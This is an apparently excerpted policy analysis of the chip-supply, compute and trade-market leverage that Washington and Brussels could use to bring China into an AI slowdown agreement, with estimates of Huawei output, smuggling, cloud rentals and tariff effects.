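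The terms of a sale matter as much as its size. Chips in a data centre that inspectors can enter, or with links too slow for large-scale training, should be less useful to a cheater, though Gan treats all compute as available for a secret program. Negotiators could also change how fast compute grows. The response time shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a cap on new capacity like the one Continuations proposes would slow or stop the decline. A deal that promised China a growing supply of unrestricted chips would speed it up.

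Tariff relief has no such direct effect. It would make China richer, and some of the money might pay for data centres, but it would not supply the equipment that a secret program needs. Washington would therefore have reason to offer a tariff cut before a shipment of chips, even if Beijing valued the two equally. Washington could also withdraw the tariff cut if China cheated, but it could not take back chips that had already reached China.

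## Measurements of China's dependence on foreign chips and chipmaking tools

As China gets better at making its own chips, an offer of chips becomes less valuable to Beijing, and the West does less damage by withholding them. Both *B* and *T* in China's condition for signing therefore shrink.

A designer such as Nvidia or Huawei lays out an AI chip's circuits with specialised software. A chip factory, or foundry, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines and other tools, then cuts each wafer into dies. A packaging plant joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep them working. Many steps in this chain have only one to three companies, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

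### The supply chain from design to servicing

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips and accounts for about 80 percent of the AI compute the country produces. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, compares Huawei with Nvidia in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 in low-precision arithmetic. Huawei plans to double performance in each of its next two generations of chips, but Epoch AI expects it to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030 because Nvidia is improving too.

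Huawei makes up some of the difference by connecting more chips. It plans to ship a system of 8,192 chips in late 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Data crossing the larger system must pass through shared links that can become congested, and Huawei has not published measurements of how much congestion slows the system.

Nvidia also has much more mature programming tools. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and are starting to be used to train some. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether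 that is technically plausible.

Most chip design software comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Epoch AI lists this software among the areas where Huawei still needs significant advances to reach its 2031 targets. By December 2025, Washington had ruled out selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B300, to China. It reviews license applications for the older H200 case by case.

China can fabricate chips in volume, but not the most advanced ones. The best mass-production process at SMIC, its leading foundry, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's next generation of chips fits about 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC devoted all of that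 capacity to Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year, far more than Huawei can currently combine with memory.

Memory is therefore the tightest constraint. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply Nvidia's HBM, and US controls have cut China off from it since the turn of 2025. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of these in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year with memory from four sources:

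| Chip | Units | Source of memory | Compute, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 345,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

An H100-equivalent is the rated arithmetic speed of one H100. The last column counts each Ascend 950 as half an H100 and assigns the rest of Epoch AI's total to the 910C. By this estimate, about 44 percent of Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign memory that the company can no longer buy legally.

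Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also projects that Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. That projection is closer to a lower bound than a forecast because it excludes the 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's units this year. The 950PR is well suited to processing prompts, but its slower memory makes it poor at generating answers.

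SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, will raise its production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Using these estimates, Epoch AI projects that Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get domestically in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from about 3 times to 9 times over the same period, so its overall advantage in computing power would fall only from about 200 times to 100 times.

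Lithography limits how dense Chinese chips can become. Export restrictions bar ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints fine layers in several passes, which reduces output and raises costs. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a US Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that chipmaking equipment was "a decisive point of strategic leverage". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for these controls, but Epoch AI's estimates also suggest a lasting constraint, since it does not expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030.

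Huawei's long-term solution is to stack layers of logic, which raises density without finer printing. It plans to use stacking in a phone chip in 2026 and in an Ascend chip in 2030. China can still import many of the necessary tools. Epoch AI found no export controls on the machines that bond wafers or dies together. The leading suppliers of these machines include EV Group of Austria and Besi of the Netherlands. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter.

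These bonding machines are among the few chip-related assets that European governments have not already withheld from China. Those governments could threaten to restrict them unless China signs a slowdown agreement, whereas the EUV ban is already in place. However, a restriction would hurt Huawei's AI chips mainly after 2030, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled a competing bonding machine in March 2026.

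Chinese factories also depend on foreign suppliers for maintenance and spare parts for the machines they already have. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) urges governments to close loopholes in the rules on DUV machines and their servicing. Ending maintenance could reduce current production, whereas a ban on new machines mainly limits expansion. Anthropic does not estimate how quickly Chinese output would fall, so it is hard to say how much leverage this threat provides.

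China depends on foreign chips for far more than AI. It imported more than $400 billion of semiconductors in 2024, more than any other good, including oil, according to Chhabra. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a model in which China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the American economy. A cutoff that included ordinary chips could therefore do more damage than one limited to AI chips, but it would cost Western and Asian suppliers far more in lost sales.

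### How much compute each country has

Of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, 72 percent went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI gets these figures from customs records and estimates of domestic production. They imply an American advantage of about seven to one, compared with five to one on the Korea Times' figures. Anthropic cites a study that puts the advantage at about eleven to one if the United States tightens its restrictions.

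The estimates differ partly because they use different units. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's separate database of chip owners and puts China's share at about 11 percent, measured in gigawatts. China's share of computing is probably lower, because its chips use more electricity for the same work. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI at 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, which is nearly twice as much computing per megawatt.

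Under a cap on gigawatts like the one Continuations proposes, this difference would leave China with roughly half as much computing as the United States if both countries had the same power allowance and China used only its own chips. Better foreign chips would be worth more to Beijing under such a cap than without one, because China could no longer make up for inefficient chips by using more electricity.

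Estimates also differ because researchers count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* starts from company accounts, disclosures and analysts' reports, which contain more information about Nvidia than about its Chinese rivals. Other researchers add up the capacity of known data centres. *US vs China* uses one such count from March 2025, which found 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China, but that dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that such figures for China are lower bounds, because they include only systems that researchers have verified.

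ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up supply and estimates China's total stock at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A second ChinaTalk analysis estimates how much compute Chinese companies need and arrives at almost the same number. The agreement is limited evidence for the total because the demand estimate depends on an assumed utilisation rate. ChinaTalk starts from a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents and divides it by a fleet-wide rate of 20 percent. A rate of 30 percent would give 1.9 million, and 15 percent would give 3.7 million. ChinaTalk is confident only that its number is right within a factor of ten.

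Epoch AI's estimates imply a smaller stock, about 2 million H100-equivalents. It estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 of these into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. All of China would then have only a little more compute than OpenAI alone, and less than twice as much under the larger estimate.

Uncertainty about how many chips have been smuggled into China would complicate any agreement that starts from a declared stock. Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a gap 13 times the size of the hidden stock of 100,000 H100s in Scher and Thiergart's example of cheating. An honest Chinese declaration would also have to include chips smuggled in against US law, and Washington would have to decide whether to tolerate them.

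The seven-to-one ratio also changes how long an agreement might last in Gan's model. It lowers the estimate of China's research capacity from 0.45 to about 0.37 of the American level. This puts China between the case where cooperation is possible for 8.0 months and the case where it is possible for 2.5 months.

### The four channels

Chinese companies get compute from domestic chips, licensed imports, smuggling and rented capacity abroad. Export controls affect each of these differently.

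Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of Chinese compute, measured by rated speed. The change followed tighter US rules that interrupted legal sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. If Huawei makes 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and accounts for 80 percent of Chinese production, China would make about 1.1 million in total.

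Licensed imports are the channel that Washington can change fastest. CFR, an American think tank, calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would give China computing power that it could not produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. CFR opposes such sales because they would help Chinese laboratories close the gap with American ones.

Smuggling is the hardest channel to measure. Epoch AI relies largely on criminal indictments and press reports, so it has to estimate how much smuggling went undetected. Trade records provide a partial check on that estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. US prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and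 two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. Alibaba and ByteDance train models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Each B200 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so together these chips supply more than 40 percent as much computing as Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. Such rentals were legal when Carnegie described them in May 2026, before the US rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres.

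In the same month, King (2026) argued in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be increasing China's compute by more than 60 percent. With a domestic stock of 2.0 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a 60 percent increase would be 1.2 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents of rented capacity. This is an estimate of what is plausible, because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. If it is roughly right, Chinese companies get more compute from renting than from all the AI chips that China will make in 2026.

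### What a year of enforcement or relaxation would change

The three cases below use these estimates to compare stricter enforcement with looser rules. Chinese production is 1.1 million H100-equivalents in each case. Annual smuggling is half of Epoch AI's low, median or high estimate of the total through 2025, assuming most of it took place over two years. The starting point includes no licensed sales, and amounts are in millions of H100-equivalents.

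| | Low smuggling | Median smuggling | High smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese production | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Growth in one year | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.90 |
| Removed by full enforcement | 0.19 (15%) | 0.37 (26%) | 0.84 (44%) |
| Added by one million H200s | 1.00 (80%) | 1.00 (70%) | 1.00 (53%) |
| Added by three million H200s | 3.00 (240%) | 3.00 (210%) | 3.00 (158%) |

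Full enforcement means that no smuggled chips reach China and that Huawei gets none of the smuggled memory that supports about 40,000 H100-equivalents of its production. Full enforcement would remove between 15 and 44 percent of a year's growth. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. The sale of three million H200s is CFR's figure, and the sale of one million is a smaller illustrative case. Legal sales would probably replace some smuggling, reducing the net gain. If they replaced all of it in the median case, one million H200s would add 0.67 million H100-equivalents instead of 1 million.

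In the median case, licensing adds about three to eight times as much as enforcement removes, so Washington can offer China more chips than it can threaten to take away. Threatening stricter enforcement also lacks a credible assurance, because an American president could hardly promise to tolerate smuggling if China signed. Refusing to license more chips is a clearer threat, since Washington could reverse the refusal once China agreed.

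If Washington cut off all of China's rented computing capacity, China could lose 1.2 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, more than it would lose through full enforcement even with high smuggling. The cutoff would reduce existing capacity as well as growth. Chinese customers have reserved much of the Southeast Asian capacity under contracts of five to seven years, so they would have a lot to lose.

The large possible gain to China from licensing also makes licensing dangerous. Three million H200s would increase China's year-end compute by 70 to 90 percent, given a stock of 2.0 to 2.8 million at the start of the year. In Gan's model, that would speed up Chinese research by about a third and make cheating considerably harder to deter.

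### Why Chinese models trail by less than Chinese compute

*US vs China*, drawing on Stanford University's AI Index and on Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers, puts the best American model only 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one in early 2026. The gap in early 2023 was between 17.5 and 31.6 points. People voting on answers to everyday questions may not notice differences that matter in difficult research, so this measure probably understates the lead. Anthropic says American systems are at least several months ahead, though it calls such estimates uncertain.

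Better algorithms partly explain why Chinese models lag by only several months despite the large gap in compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If Chinese developers had a seventh of American compute but equally good algorithms, they could match today's best American model after about 21 months at the slow rate or about 6 months at the fast one. A lag of several months is therefore plausible if progress is fast, but at the slow rate Chinese developers would need other help to stay that close.

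Some of that help comes from distillation. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. It also cites an article in Chinese state-owned media that called the practice a "back door" that the country's AI companies rely on. Anthropic sells some of these models, so it has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, and it does not estimate how far Chinese models would fall behind without the practice.

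Open publication spreads advances more widely. Barnett notes that leading AI companies still publish research on efficient training across distant sites. Chinese companies often release their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so others can run and adapt them. But Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories increasingly keep their best models private, so this could be changing.

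A company also needs far less compute to train one good model than to serve millions of customers. ChinaTalk's demand estimate assumes a training cluster of about 128,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5 percent of the stock it calculates. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This revenue gap is closer to the gap in compute than to the gap in models. Weak demand and low prices may also contribute to the revenue gap, but Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* concluded from visits to Chinese AI companies that compute shortages were holding them back.

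More chips could therefore help Chinese companies' sales more than their benchmark scores. Chips could also become more important to research, because developers will need compute to run many copies of their AI systems as those systems take over more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic argues that this will turn an advantage in chips into a lasting advantage in algorithms. If Beijing agrees, it will value access to chips more highly, and Washington will have stronger reasons to withhold that access.

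### How long the leverage lasts

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that American restrictions push China to develop its own chips faster. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, which can then invest more. Brookings recommends selling China highly capable chips, though not the best ones, to weaken the incentive to develop domestic chips. Huawei overtook Nvidia after H20 sales were interrupted, which fits this argument, and Hugging Face also links faster adoption of Chinese chips to tighter controls.

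Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main semiconductor programmes years before the controls and that Chinese chipmakers are still far behind. The timing weakens the claim that the controls caused the drive for self-sufficiency, but they could still have accelerated it. More importantly, Epoch AI's estimates suggest that extra customers and money cannot overcome the shortages of memory and advanced lithography before 2030.

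Selling China finished chips could reduce demand for Huawei's products and slow Chinese investment, whereas selling it advanced chipmaking tools would help it make its own chips and weaken Western leverage in later negotiations. Chips are therefore the better concession for a government that wants to preserve its leverage, provided that the sale is small enough to monitor.

Chinese developers may keep wanting foreign chips even as domestic ones improve. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects them to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because Chinese software is unstable and poorly documented. China must also expand quickly to keep its share, because the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

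Even so, a shipment of a given size will matter less as Chinese production grows. Three million H200s equal about 2.7 years of Chinese production at the 2026 rate. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory. The same three million H200s would then equal only two to three months of Huawei's production. That scenario assumes much faster expansion than Epoch AI's main projection, in which Huawei makes around 1 million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM in 2028, so shipments could stay valuable for longer.

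A slowdown agreement could speed up this decline. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia partly because Nvidia keeps improving. If an agreement held Nvidia's annual output at its projected 2028 level while Chinese production kept growing, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 percent as much as Nvidia in 2030 in the optimistic scenario, up from about 1 percent in 2028. Negotiators would need to limit Chinese chip production as well, or accept that the West's leverage would shrink while the agreement was in force.

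The concentration of the supply chain also matters for inspectors, who would track new chips from the factory. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this concentration "a governance asset" and says losing it would be difficult to reverse. He does not say when it might be lost, but he notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. He recommends controlling exports of chipmaking equipment to preserve it. But if controls push China to build a complete supply chain of its own, inspectors could eventually have more factories to watch, many of them in China.

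Barnett also suggests that governments promote cloud access over direct chip sales to small buyers, so that the hardware stays in large data centres that are easier to track. As a concession to China, Washington could let Chinese companies rent chips in monitored data centres abroad, and the United States and the host country could cut off access if Beijing broke the agreement. Because of that risk, Beijing would probably value rented capacity less than chips on its own soil.

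## Measurements of China's dependence on American and European markets

Offering China tariff relief would carry less risk for a slowdown agreement than selling it chips. The more China needs American and European customers, the more tariff relief is worth to it and the more a threat to close those markets would hurt.

### Export shares since 2018

China exported $3.78 trillion of goods in the first ten months of 2026, including $394.6 billion to the United States, according to customs figures in 聯合新聞網's *陸貿易順差又站上兆美元 與外貿夥伴緊張關係恐加劇* (2026). Exports to the EU were about $540 billion, an estimate based on China's total trade with the EU, from VietnamPlus' *Tăng trưởng thương mại giữa Trung Quốc và ASEAN* (2026), and its surplus with the EU, from Boursorama's *La Chine passe la marque des 1.000 milliards de dollars d'excédent commercial* (2026).

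| | 2018 | 2025 | January–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share of Chinese exports | 19% | 11% | 10% |
| EU share of Chinese exports | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| Exports to the US as a share of Chinese output | 3.4% | 2.2% | not available |
| Exports to the EU as a share of Chinese output | 2.5% | 2.9% | not available |

The 2025 column applies export shares for January to October to full-year exports of 26.99 trillion yuan (Xinhua, *China's foreign trade up 3.8 pct in 2025*, 2026) and output of 140.19 trillion yuan (National Bureau of Statistics of China, 2026). The EU figures exclude Britain throughout. Measured against output, China's dependence on American customers has fallen by about a third since 2018, while its dependence on European ones has grown.

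Much of the American decline came with the tariff escalation of 2025. Jiemian's *China's exports hit record for Jan–Oct as emerging markets offset U.S. weakness* reports that exports to the United States fell 17 percent in the first ten months of that year, while total exports rose 6.2 percent. Sales to other markets therefore grew by about 1.8 trillion yuan, three and a half times the fall in sales to the United States. Butler (2025) lists Southeast Asia, Latin America, Africa and the EU as the main destinations.

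Some of the new sales came at lower prices. Daily Sabah's *Europe faces new 'China shock' as cheap imports crowd market* (2025) reports that Chinese exports of industrial robots to the EU rose 171 percent in the year to October 2025 while their prices fell 31 percent. Exporters who lose American customers may keep their factories busy but earn less.

Exports to the United States recovered by 12.1 percent in 2026. The American share fell anyway because China's total exports grew by 22.7 percent.

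US and Chinese statistics also differ on how much the two countries trade. For the first ten months of 2025, US statistics put two-way trade at $373.6 billion, according to *陸海關總署公佈2025中美進出口貿易數據* (魏, 2026), while Chinese customs figures imply about $471 billion. Tariffs give American importers a reason to understate the value of what they buy, which may explain part of the difference. If the US figures are right, China depends less on the American market than the table suggests.

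### Goods that arrive through other countries

Rerouting makes export figures understate China's dependence on American and European markets, because Chinese customs officers record a shipment's first destination and not its final buyer. Exports to the Southeast Asian countries in ASEAN reached $627.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, almost 19 percent of China's total exports. Some of these goods stay in the region. Others are parts that factories in Vietnam or Malaysia build into products for American shops, and some are finished Chinese goods that traders relabel to avoid tariffs.

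Nobody has an exact figure for the second and third groups. If a tenth of China's exports to ASEAN ended up in the United States, the true American share of Chinese exports would be about 12 percent instead of 10. If a fifth did, it would be about 14 percent. Both are well below the 2018 share, which also excludes rerouted goods.

To threaten China's sales to Americans, Washington must therefore also tax goods from the countries in between. It has begun to do so with Vietnam, where the proposed tariff is 35 percent. The US Trade Representative's November 2026 report on Vietnam cites the country's encouragement of transshipment or failure to address it, according to The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). Pressing China this way also hurts countries whose help Washington might want.

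### What losing customers would cost

Export totals overstate what China would lose. A phone assembled in Shenzhen may contain Korean memory and Japanese camera parts, so only some of its price is Chinese income. Economists use tables of trade between industries to trace each part to its country of origin. The Chinese share, called the domestic value added in exports, is roughly four-fifths of the total. By this measure, sales to the United States support about 1.8 percent of Chinese output and sales to the EU about 2.3 percent.

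These figures are too high as estimates of lasting damage because they are calculated as if every worker and machine that served the lost market were idle. They could be too low for the first months, when laid-off workers also cut their spending.

Trade models allow for adjustment. Factories find other customers, usually at lower prices, and buyers at home switch to domestic products. In a broad class of these models, the economists Costas Arkolakis, Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare showed in 2012, the loss of real income depends on only two quantities:

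loss = 1 − (*d*₁ / *d*₀)^(−1/*e*)

Here *d*₀ and *d*₁ are the shares of a country's spending that go to its own products before and after the break, and *e* measures how easily buyers switch between suppliers. If a break with the United States raised China's share from 85 to 87 percent, China would lose about 0.5 percent of its real income with *e* at 5 and about 1.2 percent with *e* at 2. Buyers can switch more easily when they have years to do it, so the same break would do more harm at first than later.

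Models in which trade also spreads ideas give much larger losses. In a 2022 study for the World Trade Organization, Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers modeled a world split into eastern and western blocs and found losses of up to 12 percent in some regions, far more than when they left out the spread of ideas. Poorer regions lost most because they had the most to learn from richer ones. A threat to end all trade might therefore frighten Beijing more than export shares suggest, but only if Beijing believed the break would last for many years.

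Davin Chor and Bingjing Li (2021) used satellite images of night-time lights to estimate how the US tariffs of 2018 and 2019 affected local economic activity in China. Where exposure to the tariffs was one percentage point higher, the lights were 0.59 percent dimmer. The most exposed places, home to 2.5 percent of the population, lost about 2.5 percent of income per person relative to unaffected ones. But up to 70 percent of Chinese people lived where direct exposure was negligible. Because Chor and Li compare places with one another, they cannot measure a loss shared by the whole country.

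Pablo Fajgelbaum and colleagues (2020) estimated that the tariffs cost American consumers and importing companies $51 billion a year, or 0.27 percent of US output. After they counted tariff revenue and the gains of protected producers, the net loss was 0.04 percent. Chinese exporters did not lower their pre-tariff prices, so American buyers paid the tariffs.

The best-known estimate for Europe comes from David Baqaee, Julian Hinz and colleagues (2024), who modeled a much harsher event, a sudden end to German trade with China. They found a loss of about 5 percent at first, falling to about 1.5 percent in later years. Germany sells more to China than most EU members do, so the loss for the EU as a whole would probably be smaller.

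These studies measure different shocks, so their results do not show who would lose more from the same break. Lost sales allow a rougher but fairer comparison:

| Market closed in both directions | Chinese exports lost, share of China's output | Western exports lost, share of the partner's output |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.2% | about 0.5% |
| EU | 2.9% | about 1.3% |

The last column uses Chinese figures for 2026 imports and assumes annual output of about $31 trillion in the United States and $22 trillion in the EU. China would lose a larger share of its sales in both cases. But Western buyers would also lose products they cannot quickly replace, including the critical minerals that give China counter-leverage, and sales figures do not measure that harm.

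### American tariffs after the Supreme Court ruling

Until February 2026, Donald Trump could raise tariffs on China almost overnight under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict transactions with foreigners during a declared emergency. The Supreme Court then ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs (EY, 2026). The administration replaced the IEEPA tariffs with temporary ones under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. These were due to expire on 24 July 2026.

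It now relies mainly on Section 301 of the same act. Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026) notes that this section, unlike IEEPA, expressly authorises tariffs. Section 301 also requires more work, because the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) must find that a foreign practice is "unreasonable or discriminatory" (USTR 2026) and burdens American commerce. An investigation can take up to 12 months, and public comments and hearings usually come before any tariff.

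Chinese goods already face two layers of Section 301 tariffs. USTR imposed the first, of roughly 25 percent, over intellectual property during Trump's first term. Those tariffs covered $370 billion of imports and remain in force, according to Kelley Drye's *USTR Launches Broad Section 301 Investigations Regarding Excess Capacity in Manufacturing Sectors* (2026). The second layer, in place since July 2026, applies to 60 economies that USTR accuses of weak enforcement against forced labour. The rate for China appears to be 10 percent.

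On 25 November 2026, USTR proposed a third tariff, this time on economies whose policies it blames for excess manufacturing capacity. According to Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026), the rate for China would be 20 percent on most goods, 10 percent on a listed group and zero on another. USTR could raise the rate to 40 percent if China does not address USTR's complaints. Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026) calculates that the net increase would be at most 10 percentage points, because the forced-labour tariff counts towards the new rate.

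A typical Chinese product would then face a tariff of about 45 percent instead of 35. The average was also about 45 percent in November 2025, according to TBS News' *China's exports suffer worst downturn since Feb as tariffs hammer US demand*, which cites economists who think that 35 percent is enough to wipe out Chinese manufacturers' profits. Later export figures give reason to doubt that threshold. In October 2026, with tariffs at roughly 35 percent, China's exports to the United States were 32.9 percent higher than in October 2025, when they were depressed.

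The following estimates show what such changes might be worth to Beijing. They start from a 35 percent tariff and count four-fifths of any change in sales as Chinese income. In the first of the two right-hand columns, a 1 percent price rise cuts American purchases by about 2 percent, and in the second by about 4 percent.

| Change in the US tariff | Change in price for American buyers | Change in Chinese output, weak response | Change in Chinese output, strong response |
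|---|---|---|---|
| To 45% (the November proposal) | +7% | −0.2% | −0.4% |
| To 65% (if USTR raises its rate to 40%) | +22% | −0.5% | −0.9% |
| To 25% (no forced-labour tariff) | −7% | +0.3% | +0.6% |

These are upper estimates because they ignore sales to other customers. The estimates for the increases also ignore the listed goods that would be charged less, and the first row does not account for the $30 billion of goods that USTR would spare. With a weak response, the November proposal would cost American buyers about $40 billion a year in extra duty, or just over 0.1 percent of US output, and most of that would go to the Treasury. Carrying out the threat would therefore cost the United States little unless China retaliates.

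Besides Section 301, the United States can use Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which permits tariffs on imports that the Commerce Department has investigated and found to threaten national security. Section 232 tariffs already apply to steel, cars and semiconductors, among other goods. Torres Trade Law's *Proposed Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) points out that Chinese goods could be charged both Section 232 duties and the new Section 301 tariff, while USTR would exempt other economies' goods from the double charge.

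Under investment screening, a US government committee can block Chinese purchases of American businesses, and Treasury rules restrict American investment in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies. Financial sanctions go further by letting the Treasury freeze a Chinese company's American assets and bar it from dealing with American banks, which cuts it off from most dollar payments. IEEPA still authorizes these sanctions because the Supreme Court's ruling concerned tariffs.

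### Europe's trade instruments

Most of the EU's instruments answer a particular kind of unfair conduct, and the law limits the response accordingly.

- **Anti-Coercion Instrument.** This 2023 law applies when a foreign government uses trade or investment restrictions, or threatens them, to force a policy choice on the EU or one of its members. The European Commission investigates, and the member states decide by qualified majority whether coercion has occurred. If talks then fail, the EU can impose tariffs, limit exports, or restrict access to public contracts, investment and financial services.
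- **Foreign Subsidies Regulation.** The Commission can investigate companies that compete in Europe with the help of foreign state money. It can block their acquisitions or exclude them from large public tenders.
- **Procurement limits.** Under the International Procurement Instrument, the EU can close public tenders to companies from countries that shut out European bidders. It did this in 2025 to Chinese makers of medical devices for contracts above €5 million.
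- **Anti-subsidy duties.** These offset the subsidy that a foreign producer receives and cannot exceed it. In 2024 the EU imposed them on Chinese electric cars, at rates of up to 35.3 percent on top of the ordinary 10 percent tariff.

The last of these has already led to bargaining. Boursorama reports that China and the EU agreed in October 2026 to limit Chinese exports of hybrid cars, so Beijing will accept a cap on sales to keep access to the European market. The agreement also shows that the Commission can negotiate terms with Beijing beyond a tariff rate, although a limit on cars is very different from a limit on AI.

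### Which instruments could be tied to AI

US law makes it easier to promise China tariff relief in return for an AI agreement than to threaten it with new tariffs for refusing one. Section 301 allows tariffs only in response to a practice that burdens American commerce. China's refusal to slow its AI laboratories would not obviously qualify, and an importer could challenge a tariff imposed on that basis in court. But the US Trade Representative opened the overcapacity cases under a discretionary part of the law, which lets it end a tariff it no longer considers appropriate. It could lift one as part of a wider settlement, though domestic manufacturers would object.

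IEEPA provides the clearest legal basis for an economic threat about AI itself. A president could declare uncontrolled Chinese AI development a foreign threat to national security, then freeze the assets of the companies involved. The president could restrict investment on the same basis, and Washington could agree to relax either measure as part of an agreement. Section 232 would apply only if the national security threat came from imports, such as Chinese chips or robots.

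None of the four European instruments would let the EU punish China for refusing to sign an AI slowdown agreement. The EU could use the Anti-Coercion Instrument only defensively, if China imposed trade restrictions to make the EU abandon an AI policy. Foreign-subsidy rulings and anti-subsidy duties must be based on the facts of each case. To threaten China over AI, the EU would need a new trade law or foreign-policy sanctions, which require unanimity among its members. It has more freedom to offer benefits, since it can negotiate lower tariffs and easier market access as part of a trade agreement.

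Enforcement may be too slow. USTR took more than eight months to issue a proposal after opening the overcapacity cases, and its hearings begin two months after that. A new investigation could take longer than the 12 months or less available in Gan's model for responding to cheating. Negotiators could avoid the delay by suspending an existing tariff for short periods, with the tariff returning automatically unless both governments renewed the suspension.

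### Whether the sums would move Beijing

China's sales to the United States fell by about a sixth in early and mid-2025, yet China still reported growth of 5 percent for the year. This gives little support to the idea that the United States could force a strategic concession through its market alone. A leadership that expects AI to determine who wins future wars will not give up its position in AI to avoid losing a few tenths of a percent of output.

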